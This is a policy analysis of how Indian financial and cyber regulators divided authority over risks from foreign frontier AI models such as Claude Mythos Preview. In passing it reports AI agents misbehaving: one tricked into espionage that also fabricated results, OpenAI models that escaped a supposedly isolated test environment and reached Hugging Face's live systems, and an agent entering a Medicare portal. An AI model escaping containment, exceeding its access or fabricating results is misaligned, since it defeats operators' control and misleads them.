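# Who has authority when a foreign AI model creates risk at home: conflicts between AI, cybersecurity and financial regulators

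## How a model built abroad creates risk at home

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, able to write, program, analyse documents and operate other software. Its developer is the company that trains it and usually runs it. The developer answers to the law of its home state, the country where it has its seat. Banks, hospitals and ministries in other countries use the same model, or have to defend themselves against people who use it. An affected state is a country where a model developed by a foreign company creates risk or harm. Officials there have to work out which of them should act and what any of them can demand of a company that answers first to another government.

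### How a foreign model reaches its users

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes a model from the system built around it. A model is the very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. The system adds a chat window, filters and access to other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. An agent is a system that uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal with little human supervision. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer or an action.

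When a bank clerk in Mumbai asks an American model a question, the request usually travels to a data centre run by the developer or a cloud company, often in another country. The model runs there and sends back an answer, while its weights stay in the data centre. Companies build this exchange into their own software through an application programming interface (API), a standard connection for sending requests to someone else's program. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, more than in any other way.

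When a model runs on its developer's servers abroad, there is no physical product for customs officers to stop or inspectors to examine. The developer can still filter requests, refuse a customer or end the service remotely. It has less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

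Training costs so much that few countries host a frontier AI developer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The hardware costs even more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, takes three to five billion dollars of capital and at least 130 megawatts of power. Ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, updated in August 2026. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so if anything these figures overstate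 the smaller producers' role in frontier AI.

The cost of replicating an older model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. A determined government can therefore build an older model, which is enough for much routine work but leaves the country behind anyone who has the latest one.

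### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a frontier model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It held the model back because of its skill with software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to crash a program, steal data or take control of a machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Banks and governments around the world run much of the same software, so the announcement concerned them even if they were not Anthropic's customers.

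To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more sharply at writing exploits than at finding flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already repaired. Anthropic's previous best model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvement in coding and reasoning, so a rule aimed at purpose-built hacking tools would not have covered it.

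These are a developer's statements about its own product, but a government laboratory also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level security exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

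The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of about fifteen security benchmarks, found a major advance in exploit development. They can both be right, because Schneier's complaint is about finding flaws and Epoch AI's result is about exploiting them, which is the more worrying skill for an affected state.

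Anthropic responded to the danger with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained a similar one. The named partners were mostly large American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Customers could also reach the model through cloud companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) carries the same date as Anthropic's announcement.

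Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic reported in its first update to *Project Glasswing*, dated 22 May 2026, that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. In a separate scan of open-source software, which anyone may use and which often has only volunteer maintainers, Anthropic had told maintainers of about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun and that its count probably missed some fixes, but also that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

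Access to the model then widened in steps. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic had prepared the expansion with the US government and others. By then, applicants had been lobbying the company for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme to which security professionals can apply. At every stage, a private company decided which foreign institutions could use the model.

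That control is temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by the British and American governments, it completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. It remained well behind them at writing exploits. Still, a developer cannot limit a model to approved users if anyone can download it.

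### Three routes from the model to domestic harm

Attackers can use the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators passed the attack off to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive security testing, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also fabricated some results, so the operators had to check its results by hand.

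Cybercrime law applies first in such a case, because someone has entered a computer without permission and the intruder is the person to prosecute. The intruder may well be in one country, the victim in another, and the records of what the model did in a third. To the prosecutor, the developer will usually be more like a witness than a suspect, though it is based abroad.

A foreign model can also cause harm without an attacker, when domestic institutions depend on it or cannot get it. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users, and businesses that used them in their daily work had to stop mid-task. Being refused access is a less visible problem. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A bank outside the programme had to rely on other tools, while its systems might contain the same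 flaws that partners were repairing in theirs.

If the institution is a bank, financial supervision comes first. The supervisor may have no power over Anthropic, but it can ask the bank how it would keep operating if a supplier suddenly became unavailable, and how it defends itself in the meantime. These two concerns conflict because the more a bank relies on a foreign model for its defence, the more it would be harmed by losing access.

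The developer's own agent may also act on someone else's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with some of their safeguards reduced for a test, had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker was involved, and no customer had made a request. Agents can also reach systems in another country, as one did when it entered an Australian Medicare portal.

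Woodward and Rogoyski reject much of the press's description of the models as having "gone rogue", because it draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to seal the test environment. Their point also matters for deciding which law applies. A criminal charge for intrusion normally requires a person who meant to intrude, and here there may be none. AI law covers how carefully a developer tests and contains a model, so it is the natural place to start, although it may contain no rule that fits.

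### Conflict inside a government and conflict between states

Within one government, disputes over such an event are about which public body should do what. Each body has a mandate, the tasks and powers that law or government rules give it, but mandates written before frontier models existed seldom settle who should deal with one. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* describes how India's finance ministry, IT ministry and two cyber agencies all took up the Mythos risk. These disputes can be bitter and slow, but a cabinet can end them by naming a lead agency, a parliament by rewriting the mandates, or a court by interpreting them.

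States usually have no such arbiter between them. If the home state forbids a developer to serve foreigners and an affected state insists on access, each government may be acting within its own law, and neither has to accept the other's decision. They can then only negotiate or apply pressure through something the other side wants, such as entry to a large market.

The two kinds of conflict make each other worse. A developer that receives different demands from three ministries of the same country can answer the one it likes best. A government that has not decided who speaks for it is also in a weak position to bargain with the developer's home state.

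### Overlap, gap and conflict of duties

Suppose criminals use a foreign model to break into a bank. The banking supervisor demands a report because the victim is a bank, and the national cyber agency demands one because the event was a cyberattack. This is mandate overlap, in which two or more bodies have power over the same event or firm. The bank can satisfy both by filing two reports. Overlap wastes effort and can tempt each body to wait for the other, but it does not by itself make anyone break a rule.

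A mandate gap exists when no authority has power over a source of risk. The Hugging Face intrusion is probably an example. Woodward and Rogoyski cite expert comment in the press that existing AI regulation does not cover models that a developer runs internally. If that is right, no AI regulator could have inspected OpenAI's test environment beforehand, however dangerous the test. The claim is broad and may not hold in every country.

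In a conflict of duties, two rules bind the same party and it cannot obey both. For example, an affected state might order a developer to let the state's inspectors test a new model by Friday, while the home state forbids the developer to give any foreigner access without a licence. Without that licence, the developer will break one law or the other. If the home state grants it on Thursday, the conflict disappears because the developer can obey both governments.

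Agencies with overlapping mandates can agree on who leads. A gap in authority needs a new power, normally from a legislature, because existing bodies can't create one by coordinating. A conflict of duties lasts until one of the rule-makers grants an exception or gives way. One problem can also turn into another. An overlap becomes a conflict if one agency orders a bank to keep a damaged server offline as evidence and another orders it to restore payments from that server by evening. A parliament that closes a gap by giving a regulator power over foreign developers may end up requiring them to do something their home state forbids.

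## Overlapping mandates inside one government: the case of India

Overlapping mandates are common in every large government. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the American law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) describe them in fields from border security to food safety. They use the term "shared regulatory space" instead of the usual "redundancy" because it covers agencies that each hold one part of a larger task as well as agencies that do the same work.

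Sometimes lawmakers give two agencies the same function. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, and they have to agree on who leads on what. More often, each agency does similar work in its own sector. The Food and Drug Administration sets safety standards for most American food, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry. Agencies with quite different missions may also depend on each other, as border police do when they patrol land that a conservation agency manages. The most awkward arrangement requires several agencies to consent to a project, such as a power line across federal land, so any one of them can block it.

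### Why power ends up divided

Freeman and Rossi give several explanations for overlapping mandates without choosing among them. Members of Congress want the agencies their own committees oversee to share in any new power. Dividing a task can also settle a disagreement. Suppose some lawmakers want strict limits on car emissions and others want to protect established carmakers. The environmental agency alone would set a limit too strict for the second group, and the transport agency alone would set one too lax for the first. If both agencies have to act, the limit will probably fall somewhere in between, and both groups can vote for the arrangement. Lawmakers may also want specialist knowledge from more than one agency, or want to make lobbying harder by forcing lobbyists to win over two agencies. Sometimes the overlap is unplanned, because successive majorities add new powers to old ones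 and may end up with a combination that nobody would vote for as a whole.

Unplanned overlap fits India better than the point about congressional committees does. India's financial and cyber authorities were each set up to deal with a problem of the time. The Reserve Bank's founding law dates from 1934 and the securities regulator's from 1992, while the national cyber response team started work in 2004. The point about committees does not apply because the executive divides work between ministries through its own Allocation of Business Rules of 1961, which it can amend without a vote in parliament.

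### Who holds which power in India

For decades the 1961 rules did not assign cybersecurity to any single ministry. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) links this to past turf wars, including a reported attempt by the home ministry to take over the response team. In September 2024 the government amended the rules to give "cybersecurity" to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), "cyber crime" to the home ministry and the security of telecom networks to the Department of Telecommunications.

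The same rules assign banking to the finance ministry, which makes policy for the sector through its Department of Financial Services. The government is also the majority owner of the public-sector banks, including the State Bank of India. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, supervises banks and can issue binding directions to them under the Banking Regulation Act of 1949. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) protects investors and regulates the securities market under section 11(1) of its 1992 act. A bank whose shares trade on an exchange therefore has two financial regulators.

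Two cyber agencies get their powers from the Information Technology Act. Under section 70B, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) collects incident reports, issues warnings and can give directions. Under section 70A, the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) protects computer systems whose failure could damage national security, the economy, public health or safety, in sectors including banking, power, telecoms and health. CERT-In is under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), while NCIIPC is part of a technical intelligence agency that reports to the prime minister's national security adviser. A bank's payment system can therefore fall under two cyber agencies with different superiors.

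The National Cyber Security Coordinator is supposed to connect all these bodies. The government created the post in 2015 in the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime minister. The 2024 amendment gave the secretariat "overall coordination and strategic direction for cybersecurity" and, according to Bharadwaj, made the coordinator the contact point for every ministry. However, this role carries less power than one that could give the ministries orders. A task force under the coordinator, with members from fourteen agencies and ministries, began work on a new national cyber strategy in 2019, and the government had still not released the draft in September 2025. The coordinator has firmer power in telecoms, deciding which suppliers count as trusted, but a security committee has to approve those decisions.

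All the forms of sharing that Freeman and Rossi describe exist in India. CERT-In and the home ministry's cybercrime centre have, in Bharadwaj's words, "many overlapping functions", though only the cybercrime centre gathers evidence for investigations. The Reserve Bank and SEBI do similar work in different sectors. The finance ministry and MeitY have different missions but need each other when software threatens banks. These mandates overlap where banks are concerned but leave a gap for foreign developers, because none of these laws lets an Indian body approve or stop a foreign model before its release.

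### The response from April 2026

On 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the heads of India's commercial banks. Lokmat Times lists the financial services secretary, the head of CERT-In and officials from the Reserve Bank and the national payments corporation among the attendees. The National Cyber Security Coordinator is not listed, although the office may well have been working out of public view.

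According to the state broadcaster's account, News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), Sitharaman "directed" the banks to hire the best available security professionals and "advised" them to report any incident immediately to CERT-In and other authorities. But banks were already legally required to report incidents to CERT-In, while the account gives no legal basis for the hiring instruction. The government could press a public-sector bank on hiring as its majority owner. A private bank would have had to decide for itself how much weight to give a minister's instruction.

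The next day Sitharaman announced a panel under C. S. Setty, who chairs both the State Bank of India and the Indian Banks' Association. According to ThePrint's *Govt forms panel under SBI chief Setty to assess Mythos-related risks* (2026), it was to assess the risks from Mythos and propose countermeasures. Its recommendations could not bind anyone, since a trade association has no regulatory power. The Reserve Bank's cybersecurity rules for banks and CERT-In's reporting duty were already in force, so The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* was too harsh in saying that India had no safeguard in place unless one counted this panel. But neither the rules nor the reporting duty dealt specifically with an attacker who has a frontier model.

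On 26 April CERT-In published a non-binding advisory, CIAD-2026-0020, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", and rated it high severity. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* reports its warning that frontier models can find flaws, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with little human help. The advisory addresses organisations, small businesses and individuals. It recommends that organisations prepare for several simultaneous attacks, monitor their systems in real time and decide beforehand who will speak to regulators. On 25 May CERT-In added a much longer blueprint, also non-binding, with a three-phase plan. JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) says the blueprint is concerned with attackers who use AI to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

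Meanwhile the government had instructed CERT-In, NCIIPC and the financial sector to secure critical infrastructure such as power grids and telecom networks, according to Vision IAS's *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026), a digest of press reports. This instruction created no new legal duty for the companies that run the grids. The Reserve Bank sent banks its own advisory.

SEBI went furthest. Its circular of 5 May, SEBI's *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), set up a task force called cyber-suraksha.ai. The members come from the exchanges, clearing houses and depositories, from large share registrars and from other regulated firms. They are to:

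- examine the risks from AI models and devise a uniform strategy against them;
- share intelligence on threats and good practice in dealing with flaws;
- report incidents and newly discovered weaknesses on a priority basis;
- review the security of outside software suppliers.

SEBI called the document an advisory but issued it under its statutory power in section 11(1), and the annex uses "can" for some points and "shall" for others. Firms "can" consider temporary protection for flaws that have no fix yet. Exchanges and depositories "shall" direct their software suppliers to assess the risk from AI tools that detect flaws, and eligible firms that have not joined a shared security monitoring centre "shall" speed up joining. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), from the law firm AZB & Partners, classes the whole circular as advisory. A regulated firm that ignored a "shall" clause on that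 ground would be taking a considerable risk.

### The talks with Washington and Anthropic

MeitY handled the foreign side, where it had no power to issue orders. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that in late April officials were talking to the US government and to Anthropic at its headquarters, seeking equitable access for Indian companies. Business Today (2026) then cited a report that Anthropic's India team had held virtual meetings with the finance ministry, MeitY and CERT-In. The government was also reportedly asking the company to host its models in India.

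In June a few Indian organisations got access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, which could not name them. The government was still negotiating. On 25 June MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, was in Washington asking for assurance against sudden cutoffs (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). On 3 July he told a security conference that India was still talking to the Americans about Glasswing (IANS, 2026).

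Before CERT-In obtained Mythos, it set up a separate test environment with substitute models that offered roughly 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because it describes general capability, and the missing part might be the skill at writing exploits that sets Mythos apart. CERT-In got access to Mythos in the autumn. On 3 November, Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* cited IT ministry sources as saying that the agency would test the model slowly, so that using it would not do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

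Nearly seven months passed between Anthropic's announcement and the reports that India's cyber response team had the model. The evidence points to US export restrictions, rather than divided authority within India, as the cause of the delay. MeitY led the talks throughout, and the restrictions were the main obstacle that the July report identified. A single Indian agency would have faced the same restrictions.

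### When an advisory becomes an obligation

Most of what India's agencies issued in these months was formally voluntary. *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, a client note from the law firm Khaitan & Co, argues that this matters less and less. The firm concedes that the CERT-In advisory lacks the statutory force of the agency's 2022 directions. But it reports that CERT-In has previously required companies to show that they had followed relevant advisories, and it expects regulators to use a high-severity advisory as the standard for judging a company after an attack. It adds that draft amendments to India's IT rules would require compliance with advisories.

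The draft amendments are weaker support than they seem. According to AZB & Partners' summary, they concern intermediaries, companies that carry or store other people's information, such as social networks. An intermediary that ignored a MeitY advisory could lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. Most of a bank's business does not involve that protection. On 21 April, MeitY revised the draft to require each advisory to be in writing and to state its legal basis and scope. The amendments were still a draft in AZB & Partners' tracker of 1 July.

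The claim about enforcement is more plausible, but Khaitan & Co gives no example of a company that CERT-In penalised for disregarding an advisory. The firm also sells advice on incident response, so it has an interest in clients taking advisories seriously. Still, the mechanism it describes needs no new rule. If a bank suffers a breach through a flaw that CERT-In had told everyone to repair, the Reserve Bank and customers' lawyers can ask why the bank left it open. The advisory may then serve as evidence of negligence, even though it was not binding.

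Advisories let agencies make policy easily and quickly, which is useful when a threat is new. But MeitY replaced its 1 March 2024 advisory on AI two weeks later, after companies objected, and a company that had already changed its systems to follow the first version would have wasted some of that work. Overlapping mandates make this problem worse because the Reserve Bank, SEBI and CERT-In can all issue advisories to the same bank without having to check the others' text first.

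### A bank reports an intrusion

Suppose a listed bank discovers an intruder in its payment system at nine on a Monday morning. The intruder used an American model to write the exploit and has copied customer records. The bank also handles share issues for other companies, so SEBI regulates part of its business as well as its stock exchange listing.

The table lists the main reports it would have to consider. Bharadwaj describes the six-hour CERT-In rule as current in 2025. The other periods applied in the year shown for each rule, and later amendments may have changed them.

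| Recipient | Period | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | 6 hours after detection, so 3 p.m. on Monday | CERT-In direction of April 2022 under section 70B of the IT Act |
| Reserve Bank | 2 to 6 hours, so between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. on Monday | Cyber security framework for banks, 2016 |
| SEBI | 6 hours for serious incidents that affect the business it regulates | Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework, 2024 |
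| NCIIPC | In good time, through a process agreed with the centre, if the government has declared the system protected | Rules on protected systems, 2018 |
| Stock exchanges | 24 hours if the event is material and began outside the bank, 12 hours if it began inside | Regulation 30 of SEBI's listing rules, as amended in 2023 |
| Data Protection Board and affected customers | Without delay, with details to the board within 72 hours; originally due to apply from May 2027 | Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 |

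The bank may also want to report the incident to the police. India's constitution makes policing a state matter, so a state force would normally investigate, with help from the home ministry's cybercrime centre when the case extends to another state or abroad. Khaitan & Co adds that contracts with business partners may require further notices.

An attacker who used a foreign model would trigger the same reports as one who typed every command by hand, because each reporting duty depends on the intrusion, the kind of firm or the data involved. No rule in the table requires the bank to tell the model's developer about the intrusion, even though the developer may have the most complete record of what the intruder asked the model to do.

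The reports to CERT-In, the Reserve Bank and SEBI mostly duplicate each other. All three cover what happened, when, and which systems it affected, and all are due by Monday afternoon. One form could serve all three agencies, but until they agree on one, the bank's security staff have to fill in separate forms when they are most needed to stop the attack. The NCIIPC report is similar, though that centre may want more technical detail.

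Unlike the bank's other reports, the one to the stock exchanges is public. Investors should learn of a material loss quickly, but an investigator may want the intruder to believe that nobody has noticed, and CERT-In may want time to warn other banks with the same flaw before attackers read about it in the news. For most incidents, the bank can satisfy everyone with an announcement that leaves out technical details. If an authority lawfully ordered the bank to keep the whole event secret past the 24-hour limit, its duties would conflict.

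Advice on repairs also conflicts. In its May blueprint, CERT-In advises organisations to repair critical flaws within hours. SEBI's circular also calls for immediate updates, but SEBI expects every system change, even a minor one, to go through full documentation, impact analysis, review and rigorous testing. A large bank cannot always complete those steps within hours. It can argue that neither text strictly forbids making a quick repair and completing the paperwork later. But if an untested repair brings down the trading system, SEBI can fault the bank for skipping the tests, and if the bank waits and loses money, its failure to follow CERT-In's advice will count against it.

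### Would one lead agency do better?

In July, unnamed officials expected the Indian government to set up a single command centre for AI threats under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), according to *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026). The centre would direct policy on these threats, coordinate central and state departments, and include members from government, universities and AI companies. A new AI law, then in preparation, would give it legal authority. The officials' main reason for the centre was speed, because they expected the time available to react to an attack to shrink drastically within months.

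This argument has some merit. If a model can write an exploit overnight, a committee that takes days to meet will respond too late. A lead agency would also give a foreign developer one point of contact, instead of the three that Anthropic's India team reportedly dealt with, and make government instructions easier to verify. In July, the government's press office denied a media report that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). False reports can appear under any arrangement, but they are more believable when so many bodies issue instructions.

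Freeman and Rossi are sceptical of mergers. Their main example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from parts of more than forty agencies after the September 2001 attacks. Disputes over drug cases persisted, and government auditors concluded that these disputes could lead to duplicate investigations and even endanger officers. A merger may only move disputes between agencies inside a single agency. It can also remove useful checks. If the offshore drilling regulator misses a dangerous rig, the coast guard may still catch it in an inspection.

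A similar argument supports having two agencies monitor banks. CERT-In might treat an odd login at one bank as routine, while the Reserve Bank, which supervises all of them, might notice the same pattern at five. CERT-In can judge how an exploit works, but the Reserve Bank is better placed to judge what happens if a large bank stops payments for a day. A single agency would need both kinds of specialist and would still have to settle their disagreements internally.

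Freeman and Rossi acknowledge a weakness in this defence of overlap. If each agency waits for the other to act, having two is worse than having one because the second creates false confidence.

*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) offers a more useful way to frame the choice by treating overlap and coordination as separate questions. Agencies can coordinate well or badly whether or not their powers overlap. On this view, India's trouble with incident reports is poor coordination, which can be fixed without taking powers from any agency. CERT-In, the Reserve Bank and SEBI could sign an agreement to use one form and one portal. ACUS, a US government body that advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends such tools, including agreements between agencies, consultation and joint rules.

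A lead agency makes most sense for receiving and passing on the first report of an attack, and for representing the country to foreign developers and their home states. MeitY already does much of the second job. But for deciding whether a bank may reopen its payment system, the Reserve Bank's knowledge matters more than a unified chain of command.

The planned command centre also has a legal problem. The 2024 amendment gave overall coordination to the National Security Council Secretariat, which is close to the prime minister. A centre under MeitY would have to coordinate NCIIPC, which answers to the prime minister's side of government, and the Reserve Bank and SEBI, which have their own statutes. Unless the new law or a further amendment specified which body prevails, India would have two coordinators. New bodies tend to appear alongside old ones. In October, for example, the government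 formed another committee whose remit covers banking regulation, AI adoption and cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *Banking For Viksit Bharat*.

MeitY had already proposed an arrangement without a single regulator. Its India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 combine new institutions with voluntary measures and technical safeguards. An AI Governance Group, supported by an expert committee and the AI Safety Institute, would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, while existing regulators would continue to enforce the law in their own sectors. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents. All of this is advisory, and it suits slow policy questions better than an emergency such as an intrusion into the payment system. A group of senior officials could agree on a common reporting form in advance, but it could hardly settle a dispute between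 two agencies within an hour.

A year later the ministry still preferred regulation by sector. The IT ministry sources said in November 2026 that a strict rule from MeitY would affect everyone, while a sector regulator could be stricter where the risk was higher. They welcomed a draft from the telecom regulator that would make operators adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious AI incidents to the regulator. The argument about expertise is sound, but regulating by sector adds paperwork. Telecom operators must already report cyber incidents to CERT-In and security breaches to the Department of Telecommunications, each within six hours. Under the draft, some attacks could require a third report.

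## Regulating the bank instead of the model

Indian ministers could call the country's bank chiefs to a meeting and tell them what to do, but they had no such power over Anthropic. Most governments are in the same position. Indirect regulation controls a foreign developer's effects by placing duties on the domestic firms that use its model or are exposed to it.

A central bank that supervises banks can require them to prepare for intrusions, for example by keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. It can also require tests in which hired specialists try to break in, demand reports of real intrusions, and order a bank to drop a supplier that the central bank considers unsafe. A bank that refuses may face a fine, limits on its business and eventually the loss of its licence. An affected state can start at once because neither the model's developer nor the developer's home state has to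 agree.

### What a bank can control

The case for indirect regulation runs as follows:

1. The regulator controls the bank.
2. The bank controls its exposure to the model.
3. Therefore the regulator can control the risk that the model creates for the bank.

The argument for regulating the bank instead of the model is weak where it assumes that a bank controls its exposure. A bank may be exposed as a customer, because it relies on a model, or as a target, because attackers use one. The Bank of England monitors these risks separately. Its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) lists operational risks from AI suppliers as one concern and the changing external cyber threat as another. A customer can decide what data to send to the model, what the model may do, and what will replace it if it stops working, but a target has no such control over the model an attacker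 uses.

A small bank that forbids its staff to use AI and has no contract with any developer can still be attacked with a frontier model. When the vendor of its payment software learns of a flaw and releases a patch to fix it, the patch shows which part of the program has changed. Attackers can have a frontier model work backwards from that change to the flaw and write an exploit. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that current models reportedly need much less than a day for this. If the bank takes two days to test the patch before installing it, attackers have at least a day to get in.

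The bank controlled how fast it installed the patch, whether an intruder in one system could move to the next, and whether it could rebuild its systems from clean copies. It had no control over the flaw, the vendor's timing or the attackers' choice of model. A supervisor can therefore limit the damage from attacks by regulating banks, but this gives it little influence over how many attacks there are or how skilful they become.

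Even limiting the damage means balancing quick repairs against thorough testing, a trade-off that Indian banks face and the ESRB also sees in the EU. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world without any attacker being involved. It cost the 500 largest American companies alone an estimated $5 billion or more. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that a much larger volume of repairs could threaten the financial system even if nobody misused the models. A supervisor that orders every bank to patch within hours might therefore cause some of the outages it wants to prevent.

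It is unclear how likely the attack on the small bank is. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, shared the AI Security Institute's caution about simulated attacks and added that running the best models at scale is expensive. At the end of August, while banks were preparing for such attacks, The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reported that companies were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

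### The Reserve Bank of India's advisory

The Reserve Bank of India sent its advisory, "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards", to commercial banks on 27 April 2026 and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June, according to KPMG's clause-by-clause summary, *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026). The two dates probably explain why some sources date the advisory to April and others to June. Banks received it one day after CERT-In's advisory and about a week before SEBI's circular.

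The Reserve Bank's supervision department issued the document as an advisory, not a binding direction. Clause 4 deals with attackers who use AI, and clause 5 with a bank's own AI systems. The table pairs some of the main measures with related matters that a bank cannot decide for itself.

| Clause | What the bank should do | What the bank cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Repair critical and exposed systems faster, and keep an up-to-date list of software components | When the vendor or a volunteer maintainer releases a repair |
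| 4.4 | Watch for AI-assisted attacks and rehearse the response | Which model the attackers have |
| 4.6 | Use AI for security work only under approved arrangements that protect sensitive data | Whether the developer will give it access to the best model |
| 5.9 | Keep a fallback for its AI systems | Whether the developer or its home state ends the service |
| 5.10 | Treat AI agents that can enter its systems as privileged users, with minimal rights and full records | How the developer trained the agent |
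| 5.11 | Assess the risk from outside AI services | Whether a foreign developer will accept an audit |

Clause 5.10 is a good example of indirect regulation that works. If a bank gives an agent read-only access to a database, that limit holds however the developer built the model. Clause 4.3 depends much more on other companies. Even a bank with a complete list of its software has to wait for someone to write a patch, although it can isolate the affected system in the meantime.

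The Reserve Bank also wanted a gap assessment, a comparison of the safeguards an institution has with those it should have. In June, Outlook Business, citing Business Standard, reported that banks and other regulated entities had until 30 June to complete one, get their board's approval and submit a time-bound action plan. KPMG's clause list doesn't include this deadline, so the Reserve Bank may have set it in a separate instruction. Banks would have had about nine weeks from the date of their advisory, and payment operators about four weeks from theirs.

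These demands made the advisory hard to treat as optional, whatever its legal form, because a bank that submitted nothing would have stood out. Board approval also makes it harder for directors to claim after an attack that nobody told them about the weak points.

It is unclear whether the exercise made banks safer. All About Fintech (2026), an industry newsletter, predicted that institutions would meet the deadline with documents that described the right safeguards but proved little about their defences. It recommended that boards look at test results instead of test plans, and that each repair have a named owner. The prediction was based on the writer's experience and came before the deadline, but an institution can write a good plan in a month much more easily than it can replace an old payment system.

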